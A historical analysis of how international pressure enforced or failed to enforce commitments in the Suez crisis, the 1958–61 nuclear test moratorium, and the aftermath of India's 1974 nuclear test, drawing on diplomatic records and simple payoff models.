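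The Assembly met at 5 p.m. on 1 November. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, introduced a resolution, which delegates adopted early the next morning as Resolution 997, by 64 votes to 5 with 6 abstentions. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published papers on the crisis, reproduces the text. The Assembly urged an immediate ceasefire, a halt to troop movements into the area, a return behind the armistice lines and the reopening of the canal. It stated that Israel had violated the 1949 armistice, but noted only that British and French forces were "conducting military operations". It did not mention the Tripartite Declaration or condemn anyone. Since the Assembly can only recommend action on such matters, the invaders remained legally free to ignore the resolution.

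Only Australia and New Zealand voted with the three invaders. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, abstained because the resolution provided for neither a peace settlement nor a UN force to guard the borders while governments negotiated. Dulles told him the United States would welcome a concrete proposal. On 4 November the Assembly adopted a Canadian resolution giving the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, 48 hours to produce a plan. The next day it set up the command of the UN Emergency Force, the UN's first armed peacekeeping force.

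British and French paratroops landed at Port Said, at the canal's northern end, on 5 November. That evening the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent letters hinting at rocket attacks on Britain and France. More troops came ashore on 6 November, but the British cabinet decided that day to stop fighting at midnight. The French government wanted to go on, but its troops were serving under a British commander, and it reluctantly agreed to stop too.

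The UN force allowed Britain and France to leave with dignity. They had claimed to be policing a war between Egypt and Israel, so once the UN sent a force to do that, they could say their work was done. The force supervised their departure and later patrolled the border between Egypt and Israel, but it depended on Egypt's consent. *Middle East* (1956), a note in Hammarskjöld's papers, records that Egypt's representative asked him on 10 November whether the force could stay near the canal without an agreement once the foreign troops had gone. Egypt ordered the force out in 1967, shortly before its next war with Israel.

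### The run on the pound

Britain was committed to a fixed exchange rate of $2.80 to the pound. When holders of pounds sold them, the Bank of England had to buy them with its gold and dollars or let the rate fall. In *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (2001), James Boughton, a historian at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that the Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it feared that markets would take anything less as a sign of a coming devaluation.

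Fear of devaluation can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a trader sells £1 million for $2.8 million. If Britain then devalues the pound to $2.40, the trader buys the pounds back for $2.4 million and keeps $400,000. If the rate holds, the trader loses little more than the transaction cost. Each sale drains the reserves further, which makes devaluation more likely and encourages other traders to sell.

Britain's reserves stood at $2,385 million at the end of June, according to Hansard (1956), the record of debates in Parliament. They fell by $57 million in the third quarter, $84 million in October and $279 million in November, which left $1,965 million. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, told Parliament that the third-quarter fall would have been about $230 million without the dollars Britain received from the sale of the Trinidad Oil Company. Without those dollars, the reserves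 would have ended November near $1.8 billion.

Britain's trade was roughly in balance, and The Spectator (1956) called it paradoxical that a country losing dollars so fast did not face an economic crisis. Britain needed a large loan to convince traders that it could hold the pound's exchange rate, which gave the United States unusual power. Washington could use that power without attacking the pound, by declining to lend and discouraging the IMF from lending until the troops left.

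In late November Macmillan tried and failed to arrange a meeting with George Humphrey, the American treasury secretary. On 22 November he sent Humphrey a telegram, published by Britain's National Archives in *Suez and the United States*, warning that economic disaster resulting from the dispute would be a "major victory for the communists". Boughton recounts that Humphrey replied to such appeals that Britain would get support when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Humphrey warned that even then Britain would find it difficult to draw more than $561 million from the IMF.

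Oil shortages added to the pressure. Egypt had blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and on 3 November saboteurs in Syria wrecked pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq. Saudi Arabia then banned oil shipments to Britain and France. On 8 November President Eisenhower's National Security Council heard that Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil and four to six weeks' supply of refined products. Even with every available tanker in use, Europe would be 10% to 15% short.

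American oil companies had drawn up a plan months earlier to send more oil across the Atlantic, but the administration held it back. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956*, written by the diplomat Douglas MacArthur II, records that officials called the handling of oil "a vital card" and agreed to "play hard-to-get". At the National Security Council meeting on 8 November, Humphrey opposed sending oil to Europe until Britain and France complied with the UN, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). Eisenhower also wanted to stay out of the problem until a ceasefire was certain.

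Administration officials also feared that the Arab states would regard any help as support for the invasion and stop selling oil to the West altogether. Punishing Britain and avoiding an Arab embargo required the same policy, so the minutes don't show how far Washington would have gone to defend the Charter if its own oil interests had favored helping Britain.

The help came almost as soon as Britain agreed to leave. Before leaving New York on 27 November, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, gave Hammarskjöld definite proposals for removing the troops, according to Hammarskjöld's *Aide Memoire*. Washington arranged to announce the oil plan at noon on 30 November. On 3 December Britain publicly promised to remove its troops, and Macmillan's representatives went to see Humphrey. Humphrey repeated that the United States could not support a large IMF loan, then abruptly proposed that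 Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange the right to borrow another $739 million. Together, the two sums equalled Britain's entire IMF quota.

Macmillan had to publish the November losses the next day, but he could also announce that Britain was applying to the IMF, that an American government agency would lend against Britain's dollar securities, and that the American Treasury would recommend that Congress amend an old loan agreement under which Britain was claiming a waiver of interest. The IMF's rules forbade lending to cover a large and sustained flight of capital, which was essentially Britain's problem. Its board approved the money anyway on 10 December, with only Egypt abstaining.

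### How much was money?

The ceasefire and the departure of the troops need separate explanations. When the cabinet stopped the fighting on 6 November, Britain's reserves were still above $2 billion. Britain also faced a lopsided vote in the Assembly, Soviet threats and a furious opposition at home, and Israel had nearly finished its campaign, so little fighting remained for Britain and France to stop. Any of these might have been enough to bring about the ceasefire.

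Most histories of the crisis report that Macmillan frightened his colleagues that day by telling them Britain had lost £100 million in a week. At the official rate that is $280 million, almost exactly what Britain lost in all of November. If the reports are right, the cabinet was reacting partly to a loss that had not yet happened.

Financial pressure explains the withdrawal much better than diplomatic pressure does. For almost four weeks after the ceasefire, the British government set no deadline for removing its troops, although the UN General Assembly had voted overwhelmingly for an end to the invasion. It set one on 3 December, the day before it had to reveal that its reserves had fallen below the floor. Boughton concludes that without financial support Britain would have had to abandon sterling's exchange rate.

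Criticism in the Commonwealth and at home was strong but not unanimous. India voted for Resolution 997, Canada abstained, and Australia and New Zealand supported Britain. Two junior ministers resigned and crowds protested in Trafalgar Square, but the Conservative government kept its parliamentary majority. The opposition's criticism became more damaging once Labour could point to the reserves. Harold Wilson, Labour's economic spokesman, accused the government of using "one of our last lines of reserve" to pay for the expedition, according to Hansard.

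The UN vote helped the United States put pressure on Britain. Washington was threatening the currency of its closest ally, and State Department officials warned that withholding oil would weaken NATO's defences and Europeans' faith in the alliance. The Assembly's vote made this policy easier to defend, which lowered what Thompson calls the political cost of sanctions. It also gave Humphrey a public condition for releasing the money, because he could ask Britain to obey 64 governments rather than him. Breuss-Burgess notes that diplomatic historians long attributed the outcome to American pressure alone, while more recent historians give international organisations a larger role. The two explanations are compatible, since the United States controlled the credit but relied on terms the Assembly had set.

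The other two invaders were less exposed to this pressure. France had arranged in October, before the attack, to draw on the IMF, and the franc was not freely convertible, so speculation was not a serious threat. France left because it could not easily stay without Britain.

Israel held out longest because it wanted guarantees about Gaza and the Strait of Tiran before withdrawing. By 19 February 1957 the British cabinet thought the United States might vote for UN sanctions against Israel, according to minutes in the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Resistant to Offering Guarantees in Exchange for Israeli Withdrawal from Sinai* (1957). The last Israeli troops left Egypt in March, after Washington said it would support free passage through the strait and the UN agreed to station its force there. Unlike Britain and France, Israel gained something by holding out.

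Lasting damage to Britain's reputation is harder to find. Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, complained that the plotters had "kidded" the United States and the Commonwealth. But in July 1958 the United States signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain, which suggests that it still trusted British promises. A change of leader probably helped, since much of the blame fell on the prime minister, Anthony Eden, who resigned in January 1957. However, his successor, Macmillan, had also backed the invasion from the start.

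### Hungary in the same weeks

On 4 November, while the Assembly was planning its force for Egypt, Soviet tanks attacked Budapest to crush a revolution. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, and the Council called a second emergency session by the same procedure. That day the Assembly voted 50 to 8, with 15 abstentions, to call on the Soviet Union to stop its attack and withdraw its forces. India, which had voted against the invasion of Egypt, abstained. Later in November the Assembly passed Resolution 1127 (1956) by 55 to 10, with 14 abstentions, and in December it expressly condemned the Soviet Union for violating the Charter. The Soviet Union replied that the Hungarian government had invited its troops and that the UN had no right to interfere. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

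The Assembly used harsher language about Hungary than about Suez and achieved much less. No government could withhold anything Moscow needed. The Soviet Union had its own oil, its currency did not trade on foreign markets, and it was not asking Washington for a loan. The Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland boycotted the Melbourne Olympics in protest, which did the Soviet leaders very little harm. The United States could have used force, but that would have risked a nuclear war.

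The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also had more to lose by leaving. Soviet leaders feared that if Hungary left their alliance, other countries would follow, and they might have accepted heavy financial losses to prevent that. The canal mattered to Britain partly because of oil and trade, and the invasion was damaging both. Britain therefore had less to lose by withdrawing and also depended on American credit, and two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

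Washington also worried that the invasion of Egypt would be likened to the Soviet invasion of Hungary. The Office of the Historian's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30* shows that Dulles spoke by telephone on 30 October with Eisenhower, who was drafting a letter to Eden, and suggested warning Eden that the West would end up "in the same pasture as the Soviets in Hungary". At the meeting on 4 November, officials feared that cooperating with Britain and France over oil would damage America's standing in Asia and Africa. The United States therefore kept its distance from the breach partly to protect its own reputation.

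### Why London did not see it coming

Financial pressure reversed the invasion but did not deter it. By the time the troops left, people had died, the canal was blocked and Nasser was more popular than before. The threat of that pressure might have deterred the British cabinet if ministers had believed it, since they gave way within weeks once the losses were real. In the earlier inequality, London seriously underestimated R, the retaliation.

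Macmillan was responsible for much of the error. In late September he attended the IMF's annual meeting in Washington and asked Humphrey about help. Humphrey promised nothing, but Macmillan came home confident that his American friends would support the pound. His mother was American, and he relied heavily on what he saw as a special relationship. Sir Edward Bridges, the Treasury's senior official, had warned him earlier that month that Britain could not safely act without American support.

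Macmillan expected to turn to the IMF if Washington refused to lend. Boughton points out that Macmillan's reasoning was not quite consistent. He thought the IMF would lend modest sums because it stayed out of politics, and much larger sums because Britain was one of its two main founders. A large loan would depend almost entirely on American approval. During October, as the cabinet prepared for war, the reserves fell too slowly to give him much reason to reconsider. He did not arrange a loan, although France did.

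American signals were less clear than they look in hindsight. Eisenhower had written to Eden more than once to oppose the use of force, but neither he nor Humphrey had said what the United States would do to the pound if Britain went ahead. Before the invasion, according to the Office of the Historian's record of their conversation, Dulles predicted to the president that talks with Nasser and a Security Council debate would make it hard for the British to go to war. If Dulles expected diplomacy to prevent an attack, he had less reason to threaten Britain financially.

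The plotters may also have misjudged the effect of the US presidential election on 6 November. They could hope that Eisenhower would avoid a quarrel with Britain, France and Israel in the last week of his campaign, but Klingaman argues in *The Suez Crisis and the American Presidential Election of 1956* that the outbreak of war helped to secure his re-election.

Secrecy made all these mistakes harder to correct. The British could not ask the Americans how they would respond to an invasion without revealing that they were planning one. On 5 October Dulles told Lloyd and the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, that he felt "somewhat out of touch" with their thinking, according to Lodge's (1956) notes, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Secretary Dulles' Suite, Waldorf Astoria, New York*. If Lloyd and Pineau had answered honestly, the Americans would have had more than three weeks to explain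 the consequences of an invasion.

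## Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1963: a voluntary pause is broken

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had each announced a halt to nuclear testing without signing an agreement, so their promises were weaker than the UN Charter. Historians call this arrangement the test moratorium. It had lasted almost three years when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Britain had left Egypt because it needed American money, but the Soviet Union's critics had no such leverage and had to rely on public opinion.

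### Three promises and no treaty

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. The American Bravo test of 1954 had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what its designers expected. Its radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. That May, President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 Dulles, his secretary of state, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Fear of public opinion therefore helped start the pause.

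At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower said that the United States would stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, so the Soviet halt lasted only about six months. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the joint pause from November.

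The promises soon changed. In August 1959 the Soviet government said it would not test again unless the Western powers did. In December Eisenhower announced that the American pledge would lapse at the end of the year. The United States would then be "free" to resume testing, but it would hold off voluntarily while the treaty talks continued and would announce any resumption in advance. France, which had made no such pledge, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960. Because France belonged to NATO, Soviet officials could argue that the West was still testing.

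The talks stalled over underground tests. New American data suggested that these were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Dulles saw at once that the Soviets would regard the change of position as "a breach of faith". American analysts had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. By July 1960 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States and Britain wanted about twenty.

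### Each side waits for the other

By 1961 American and Soviet military leaders wanted to test again. Robert McNamara, the new American defence secretary, argued in May that tests would make the country's weapons cheaper and more effective. Some officers claimed that the Soviet Union was already secretly testing underground, and the director of central intelligence could not rule it out. He had told President Kennedy in April that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck".

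A panel of scientists saw no urgent need to resume testing. Kennedy told the National Security Council in early August that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon, but the UN problem is a serious one". He had already decided to prepare for tests no earlier than 1962.

Whoever tested first could expect most of the blame. Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*, quotes an Indian statement of 28 July that any state resuming tests "would become primarily responsible" for the consequences. Bundy (1961), in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, reports that George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, thought the Soviets were hoping the United States would test first and open the way for Soviet tests.

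Suppose that each side would gain 6 from testing, and that the first to test would lose 8 in standing abroad while the second would lose only 1. Neither side wants to test first, but each would test once the other had. If a crisis raises one side's gain to 10, that side tests and the other follows, because it would now lose only 1 instead of 8. Concern for standing abroad can sustain such a pause for years, but it does very little to prevent further testing once one side has broken the pause.

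The crisis in this case was over Berlin. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western occupation rights in West Berlin, and in August the East Germans began to build the wall. The Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) gives the American intelligence agencies' view a week after the Soviet announcement. They thought the Soviet armed forces had been pressing for tests, mainly to develop missile defences, and that Western firmness over Berlin had added a political motive. No American test was in prospect, so the Soviet leaders had to decide whether to be the first to resume testing.

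### Fifty megatons

The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August (31 August in Moscow). American intelligence had learned of it beforehand, according to the Office of the Historian, and the White House replied within about two hours. American acoustic sensors detected the first explosion almost immediately.

On 3 September Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime minister, proposed an immediate end to atmospheric tests, without requiring inspectors. The Soviet Union conducted a second test the next day and a third soon afterwards. Khrushchev formally rejected the offer on 9 September.

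In October Khrushchev told the Communist Party congress that the series would include a 50-megaton bomb. The US government told its diplomats to attack the plan as "nuclear blackmail", but to focus on the size of the bomb, because the United States might itself want to test smaller ones in the atmosphere. The UN General Assembly then adopted a resolution urging the Soviet Union to cancel the explosion, but the Soviet Union went ahead on 30 October.

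The Assembly's appeal was an unusually clear test of condemnation as a deterrent. Governments knew what the Soviet Union intended and roughly when, and nobody could have hidden an explosion of that size, so the chance of discovery in the earlier inequality was 1. But the resolution threatened no retaliation, and the Soviet Union had already received much of the criticism over the previous two months. Khrushchev did not test a 100-megaton bomb, but he had privately ruled that out in early September, so the appeal was not the reason.

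### The response in Belgrade

The leaders of 25 countries aligned with neither Cold War bloc began a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first test. According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, delegates called the Soviet announcement "lunacy" and said it made a mockery of their meeting. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, told reporters that he opposed all nuclear tests. *Borba*, the official Yugoslav Communist newspaper, wrote that Moscow's reasons did not justify its decision. Edward Murrow, who ran the American government's overseas information agency, considered that editorial highly significant (*Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, 1961).

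The leaders were much milder as a group. Yugoslavia's president, Tito, told them on 3 September that he could understand the reasons the Soviets had given and was more surprised by the date they had chosen. The conference sent Khrushchev and Kennedy the same appeal to meet and negotiate. Nehru and President Nkrumah of Ghana took it to Moscow, and the presidents of Indonesia and Mali to Washington.

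Kennedy resented being treated as equally responsible. Indonesia's foreign minister, Subandrio, later described the Washington meeting to Khrushchev, according to the Soviet minutes (*Record of Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and Subandrio*, 1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive). By his account, Kennedy accused President Sukarno of siding with the Soviet Union because Indonesia had not criticised the tests, and Sukarno replied that Western preparations for war had left Moscow no alternative. Subandrio also said that Indonesia could not stand firm in its dispute with the Netherlands without the Soviet Union. He had every reason to tell Khrushchev what he wanted to hear, but this is a plausible explanation for Indonesia's silence, because governments have a strong motive to overlook breaches by a country they rely on for support.

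Others were more worried about a war over Berlin, and a public condemnation of Moscow could have ended their attempt to mediate. Washington had also done little to win them over. *Two Roads to Belgrade*, a study of British and American policy towards the conference, contrasts Britain's quiet encouragement of moderate governments to attend with the Kennedy administration's initial "standoffishness".

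The US government may have exaggerated how much a firmer statement from the Belgrade conference would have achieved. The Soviet Union had already resumed testing when the conference opened, and it later ignored the General Assembly's much more specific appeal.

### What Khrushchev expected

When Nehru reached Moscow on 6 September, he told Khrushchev the decision was a blow to people around the world. They had believed testing was over, he said, and Khrushchev had done much to encourage that belief. Khrushchev answered that the West had threatened war over Germany and that his own people would have condemned him for not strengthening the country's defences. He added that the Soviet Union had set off less than a third as many explosions as the United States, Britain and France, and complained that nobody was appealing to the French.

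The Soviet minutes, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), also show how Khrushchev hoped to use the opinion of neutral countries. He admitted that the tests had made it harder for Kennedy to compromise over Berlin, because Kennedy's opponents would accuse him of giving in to fear. If the neutral countries called for a settlement, Kennedy could say he was listening to them. Khrushchev told Nehru that the United States would not defy the opinion of the whole world. He evidently expected this pressure to sway Washington, even though it had not stopped Moscow from testing.

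American analysts believed the timing was deliberate. They thought the Soviets expected the shock to make the leaders in Belgrade more anxious for East-West talks, and expected to limit the damage by lobbying at the conference. The analysts inferred this without any record of the discussions in Moscow, but the conference's demand for a summit was close to what the analysts thought Khrushchev wanted.

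The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would damage the test ban talks and the cause of disarmament. At lunch, Khrushchev rebuked Sakharov in front of the guests and told him to leave politics to the politicians. So Khrushchev had heard the objection seven weeks before the announcement and judged the diplomatic damage acceptable.

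American analysts put the final decision to resume testing in late July, somewhat later than Sakharov's account implies. They thought the Soviets had been preparing the test sites for "many months" so that they could begin whenever their leaders chose. Neither side had promised not to prepare. In November senior American officials concluded that no treaty clause could prevent secret preparations, according to minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

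### The United States follows

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, called the Soviet announcement "a bonanza" rather than "a blow". He wanted Kennedy to spend September and October seeking UN resolutions against the tests and to resume American testing only if Moscow refused to stop. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy)*, McCloy agreed that Washington should exploit the propaganda advantage, but he opposed going to the UN because he assumed that American tests would soon follow.

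Kennedy waited five days before ordering underground tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion. "They had spit in our eye three times," he told Stevenson, adding that Khrushchev wanted people to think he had the Americans on the run. Kennedy cared about his country's reputation for restraint but was more afraid of appearing weak. He had wanted the first American explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the test on 15 September produced only 2.6 kilotons because nothing bigger was ready.

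Fear of public reaction delayed American tests in the atmosphere for longer. In October the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, advised Kennedy to approve them while the Soviets were still testing, because criticism would be more severe afterwards. Kennedy held off until April 1962. By then, American and British experts had warned that the Soviet Union could gain an overall advantage in two or three years if the United States did not test in the atmosphere. Most of the tests took place over the Pacific, and Kennedy asked for one Nevada test to come last because he feared photographs of its mushroom cloud. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

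The Soviet Union did lose some trust, in a narrow area. In the spring of 1961 the United States and Britain were still offering a three-year moratorium on small underground tests as part of a wider treaty with inspections. After the Soviet test series, Seaborg opposed any return to an uncontrolled moratorium in a letter of 7 October (Office of the Historian, *October 1961*). On 6 November the General Assembly backed an Indian resolution for a new pause by 71 votes to 20, with 8 abstentions. Both the Soviet Union and the Western nuclear powers voted against it, according to a note in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* (Rusk, 1961). Later that month Moscow proposed a ban on all tests except those underground, which would be under an indefinite moratorium without inspectors. The United States and Britain refused.

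The Soviet Union found it harder to get another agreement that relied on its word alone, but its partners kept negotiating with it about the same weapons. Downs and Jones would expect this kind of penalty.

### From fallout to a treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Some historical accounts treat it as a delayed victory for public opinion. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a reference page, credits concern about fallout with forcing the governments to negotiate. The National Security Archive's *State Department Officials Pointed to Soviet "Technical Violations"* (2013) more cautiously describes the treaty as a significant response to the international outcry.

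The treaty's terms support this reading, since it banned the tests that spread the most fallout and allowed those that normally spread little. Years of campaigning against fallout also helped the treaty win wide public support in the United States, where the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

But governments had been negotiating since 1958, and Khrushchev rejected a ban limited to these environments until the late spring of 1963, long after the loudest protests. By then both sides had completed large test series. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them, and Kennedy hoped that a treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. Khrushchev seems to have seen a chance to isolate China, with which he was in a bitter quarrel.

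A limited ban also avoided the dispute over inspections. In early 1963 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five, but the Soviets would not accept more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors because the Americans could detect those tests from outside the Soviet Union, as they had done on 1 September 1961.

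CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. Public opinion seems to have had most influence when governments could satisfy it without giving up much. In 1961, satisfying it would have required the Soviet Union to give up tests that its armed forces thought they needed. By 1963, a government could stop contaminating the air and continue developing weapons by testing underground, although this was more expensive.

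Even then, France and China refused to sign the treaty despite public opinion, because they still depended on atmospheric tests. France held about 50 more over the South Pacific, stopping in 1974, and China held its last in 1980.

### What the treaty added

The three countries had no shared text setting out what they had promised in 1958, when the promise would end or how much warning they owed one another. By September 1961, the Soviet Union could therefore argue that it was legitimately withdrawing from the pause, because French tests had released it from its pledge, Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume testing, and it had announced its own decision openly. Nehru and most of the press thought it had broken its word. A slowdown that leaders of AI companies merely call for would be open to the same dispute.

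The treaty specified where the signatories could not test. A member could leave only if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to give three months' notice. Notice gives the other members time to prepare, which reduces the advantage of a sudden exit. America's military chiefs supported ratification on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring of other countries.

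The three original signatories have never openly resumed atmospheric testing. That record is much better than the moratorium's, but the treaty also required less of them, so their having signed it can't fully explain the difference.

Signing also did not ensure that anyone would publicise violations. The treaty prohibited underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. American monitors detected debris from a Soviet test in January 1965, and Soviet diplomats denied that any had crossed the border. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high, and Canada detected particles from it.

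The two governments complained to each other in private. By 1971 an American official was referring to a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep such leaks out of the news, though this may have been just a habit that suited both sides. Both governments wanted to keep testing underground, and Washington feared that publicity would strengthen opposition to all nuclear tests.

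## India's nuclear test, 1974: suppliers cut off a buyer and tighten the rules

On 18 May 1974, India exploded its first nuclear device in a shaft beneath the Rajasthan desert. India had joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but that treaty allowed underground tests. The test didn't violate the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) either, because India had refused to sign it. Most states promise under the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons. The dispute was over the device's plutonium, which came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada and the United States could refuse to sell India more nuclear technology, whereas the Soviet Union's critics in 1961 had nothing comparable to withhold.

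### What India had promised

Canada agreed on 28 April 1956 to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, as foreign aid. The agreement, summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium.

A uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel for use in a bomb. Martin (1996), in *Exporting Disaster*, notes that CIRUS was modelled on a Canadian reactor intended to make plutonium for American weapons. Yet CIRUS had no safeguards, which are inspections and audits to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, says this was partly because Canada and India made their deal before the creation of the International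 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now carries out such inspections.

The suppliers therefore relied on India's word. According to Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable from the American embassy on the day of the test, India promised in the American contract to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The contract did not specify whether an explosion could be peaceful. American and Soviet engineers were then experimenting with nuclear explosives for digging canals and reservoirs, so the idea of a peaceful explosion was less strange than it sounds now. IDSA's *NPT@50* (2020) recounts that India argued during the NPT negotiations that peaceful uses included such explosions. The United States thought it too dangerous for more countries to have the devices, and offered to provide the explosions as a commercial service.

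Both suppliers rejected India's interpretation before the test. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, whatever its purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. India did not accept either country's interpretation.

Whether India breached its promise depends partly on what it intended. Schneider found "no dissimulation", because Indian officials had said openly that they were studying nuclear explosives. Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India cheated and that it now admits it was testing a weapon design. That admission badly weakens India's defence. But in 1974 a government that wanted to overlook the test could still point to the promise's vague wording.

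### What India could foresee

India probably had a better idea of what to expect than the British cabinet, which misjudged the American response in 1956. In February 1972, State Department analysts wrote that India was fully aware that a test would put foreign aid at risk, and predicted that it would call any test peaceful. That August, American intelligence agencies judged that foreign reactions were "becoming less important" to India and that a test would be "extremely popular at home". Both assessments appear in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

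Washington did little to make India expect worse consequences from a test. An interagency study proposed ways to discourage a test but warned that visible American pressure might hasten it, because relations with India were so poor. The study went to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in September 1972 and sat on his desk. The Soviet Union tried to talk India out of testing but did not criticise it afterwards.

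The penalties went well beyond the loss of Canadian help. Suppliers formed a group to restrict nuclear trade, and the United States changed its export law. Nobody had threatened either step before the test, so neither could have deterred India.

### The suppliers respond

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days. It then tried to negotiate stronger safeguards, and when the talks failed it formally ended the relationship in May 1976, as Martin records. The Soviet Union replaced some of what Canada had supplied.

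The United States moved more slowly, partly because its own heavy water had gone into CIRUS. In June 1974, Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion; World Food Conference'* (1974). The heavy water later became a scandal in Congress. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, argues that there would have been no Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act without CIRUS and the exposure of the secret American role.

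Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. It barred nuclear exports to any country the NPT did not count as a nuclear-weapon state unless the buyer accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the country instead of only the imported ones. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station, which American companies had built near Bombay. India complained that the United States was breaking a 1963 agreement to fuel the station for decades. France took over the supply in 1982.

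### A club that needed France

Kissinger, by then secretary of state, also wanted the exporting countries to agree on common rules. The NPT required safeguards on nuclear equipment but did not cover technology as such, and France had not signed it. He brought together the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in London in April 1975. Its seven founders were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

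French participation mattered most because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. To see why, suppose each supplier would earn 3 from selling a reprocessing plant and lose 5 if the buyer built a bomb. If every other supplier refuses to sell, a supplier that sells has a net loss of 2, so it also refuses. But if France is going to sell anyway, the buyer will build a bomb whatever the other suppliers do, so a supplier that refuses still loses 5 and gives up the 3 it could have earned.

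France feared looking like part of a cartel against poorer countries. To win it over, Kissinger promised that the suppliers' group would decide by consensus and that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the result as a lowest common denominator. By November 1975 the suppliers had agreed to ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives of any kind, which closed the gap India had used. They also agreed to require safeguards on a list of exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment or reprocessing technology. Canada wanted to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, but France refused.

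The guidelines were voluntary, and the group stopped meeting after September 1977. Stewart blames this on France's opposition to full-scope safeguards and a change in American priorities under President Carter, who concentrated on reprocessing. The group next met in March 1991, after the world had learned of Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1992, eighteen years after India's test, it made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports.

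### The cost to India's power stations

India's power programme suffered delays. Canada had been helping to build two reactors in Rajasthan. The first took a little over eight years from the start of construction to commercial operation in December 1973. The second was still under construction when Canada withdrew, and it took thirteen years, entering service in April 1981. The difference suggests that Canada's withdrawal delayed the second reactor by roughly five years, though Indian engineers might have fallen behind schedule even with Canadian help.

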